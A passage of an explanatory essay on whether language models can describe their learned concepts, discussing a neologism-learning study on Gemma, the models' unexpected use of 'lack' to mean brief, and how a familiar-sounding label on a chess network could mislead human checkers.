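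*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up study by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), gives some support to the first reply. The researchers taught Gemma new words for seven simple kinds of answer, including flattering answers, wrong answers and answers that overuse the word "like". They then asked Gemma what each word meant, put its description into new prompts in place of the word, and measured how far the answers moved from Gemma's usual style to the style of the training examples. On average, the new words moved the answers 92% of the way and Gemma's long descriptions moved them 83%. The first synonym Gemma suggested moved them only 25%.

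On average, ordinary language therefore did nearly as well as the new words if the description was long enough, but it failed in some cases. For answers that overuse "like", the new word achieved 103% and the description 32%. All seven styles were also easy to describe in English, which may not be true of a concept that only a machine has. Hewitt notes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody has yet worked out under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

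### When the same word means something else

The follow-up study also found that two models apparently took "lack" to mean something like "brief", a meaning it doesn't have for people. After the researchers trained a new word to mean single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. They thought this was a mistake, but when they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase reduced the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

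A familiar label can mislead people more easily than one that sounds wrong, such as "lack" as an explanation of a short answer. If a chess network displays "outpost" next to its knight moves, a master who checks 50 positions may find the label correct every time and assume that the network uses the concept as players do. But the network might follow another rule that happened to produce the same 50 moves, or its "outpost" score might also carry information about other things, which is called leakage. The master would then expect the wrong move when the network's rule and the players' rule conflicted. Finding the concept inside the network is not enough to prevent this mistake, since Lomasov and colleagues could read it most accurately in early layers, far from where the network selects a move.

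This kind of mistake can be worse than having no explanation. A master who recognizes the vocabulary in an explanation may stop testing the network, but would presumably keep testing it if there were no explanation. In medicine, a doctor could approve a system because it names the findings that radiologists name, and then rely on it for patients unlike those in the test.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words do not settle whether an explanation reflects what a model does. They consider a word successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as getting the model to do what they want. That standard is too weak for checking explanations. The word "lack" partly meets it because it makes models give shorter answers, but a person who read "lack" as an explanation would not expect a short answer.

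In a stricter test, masters could see a network's explanations for one set of positions and then predict its moves in new ones, including positions where an outpost and another feature favor different moves. Other masters would make the same predictions after seeing only the network's moves in the first set. If both groups predicted equally well, "outpost" might still be a good reason for a move and a useful word for a coach, but it would not help anyone check the network.
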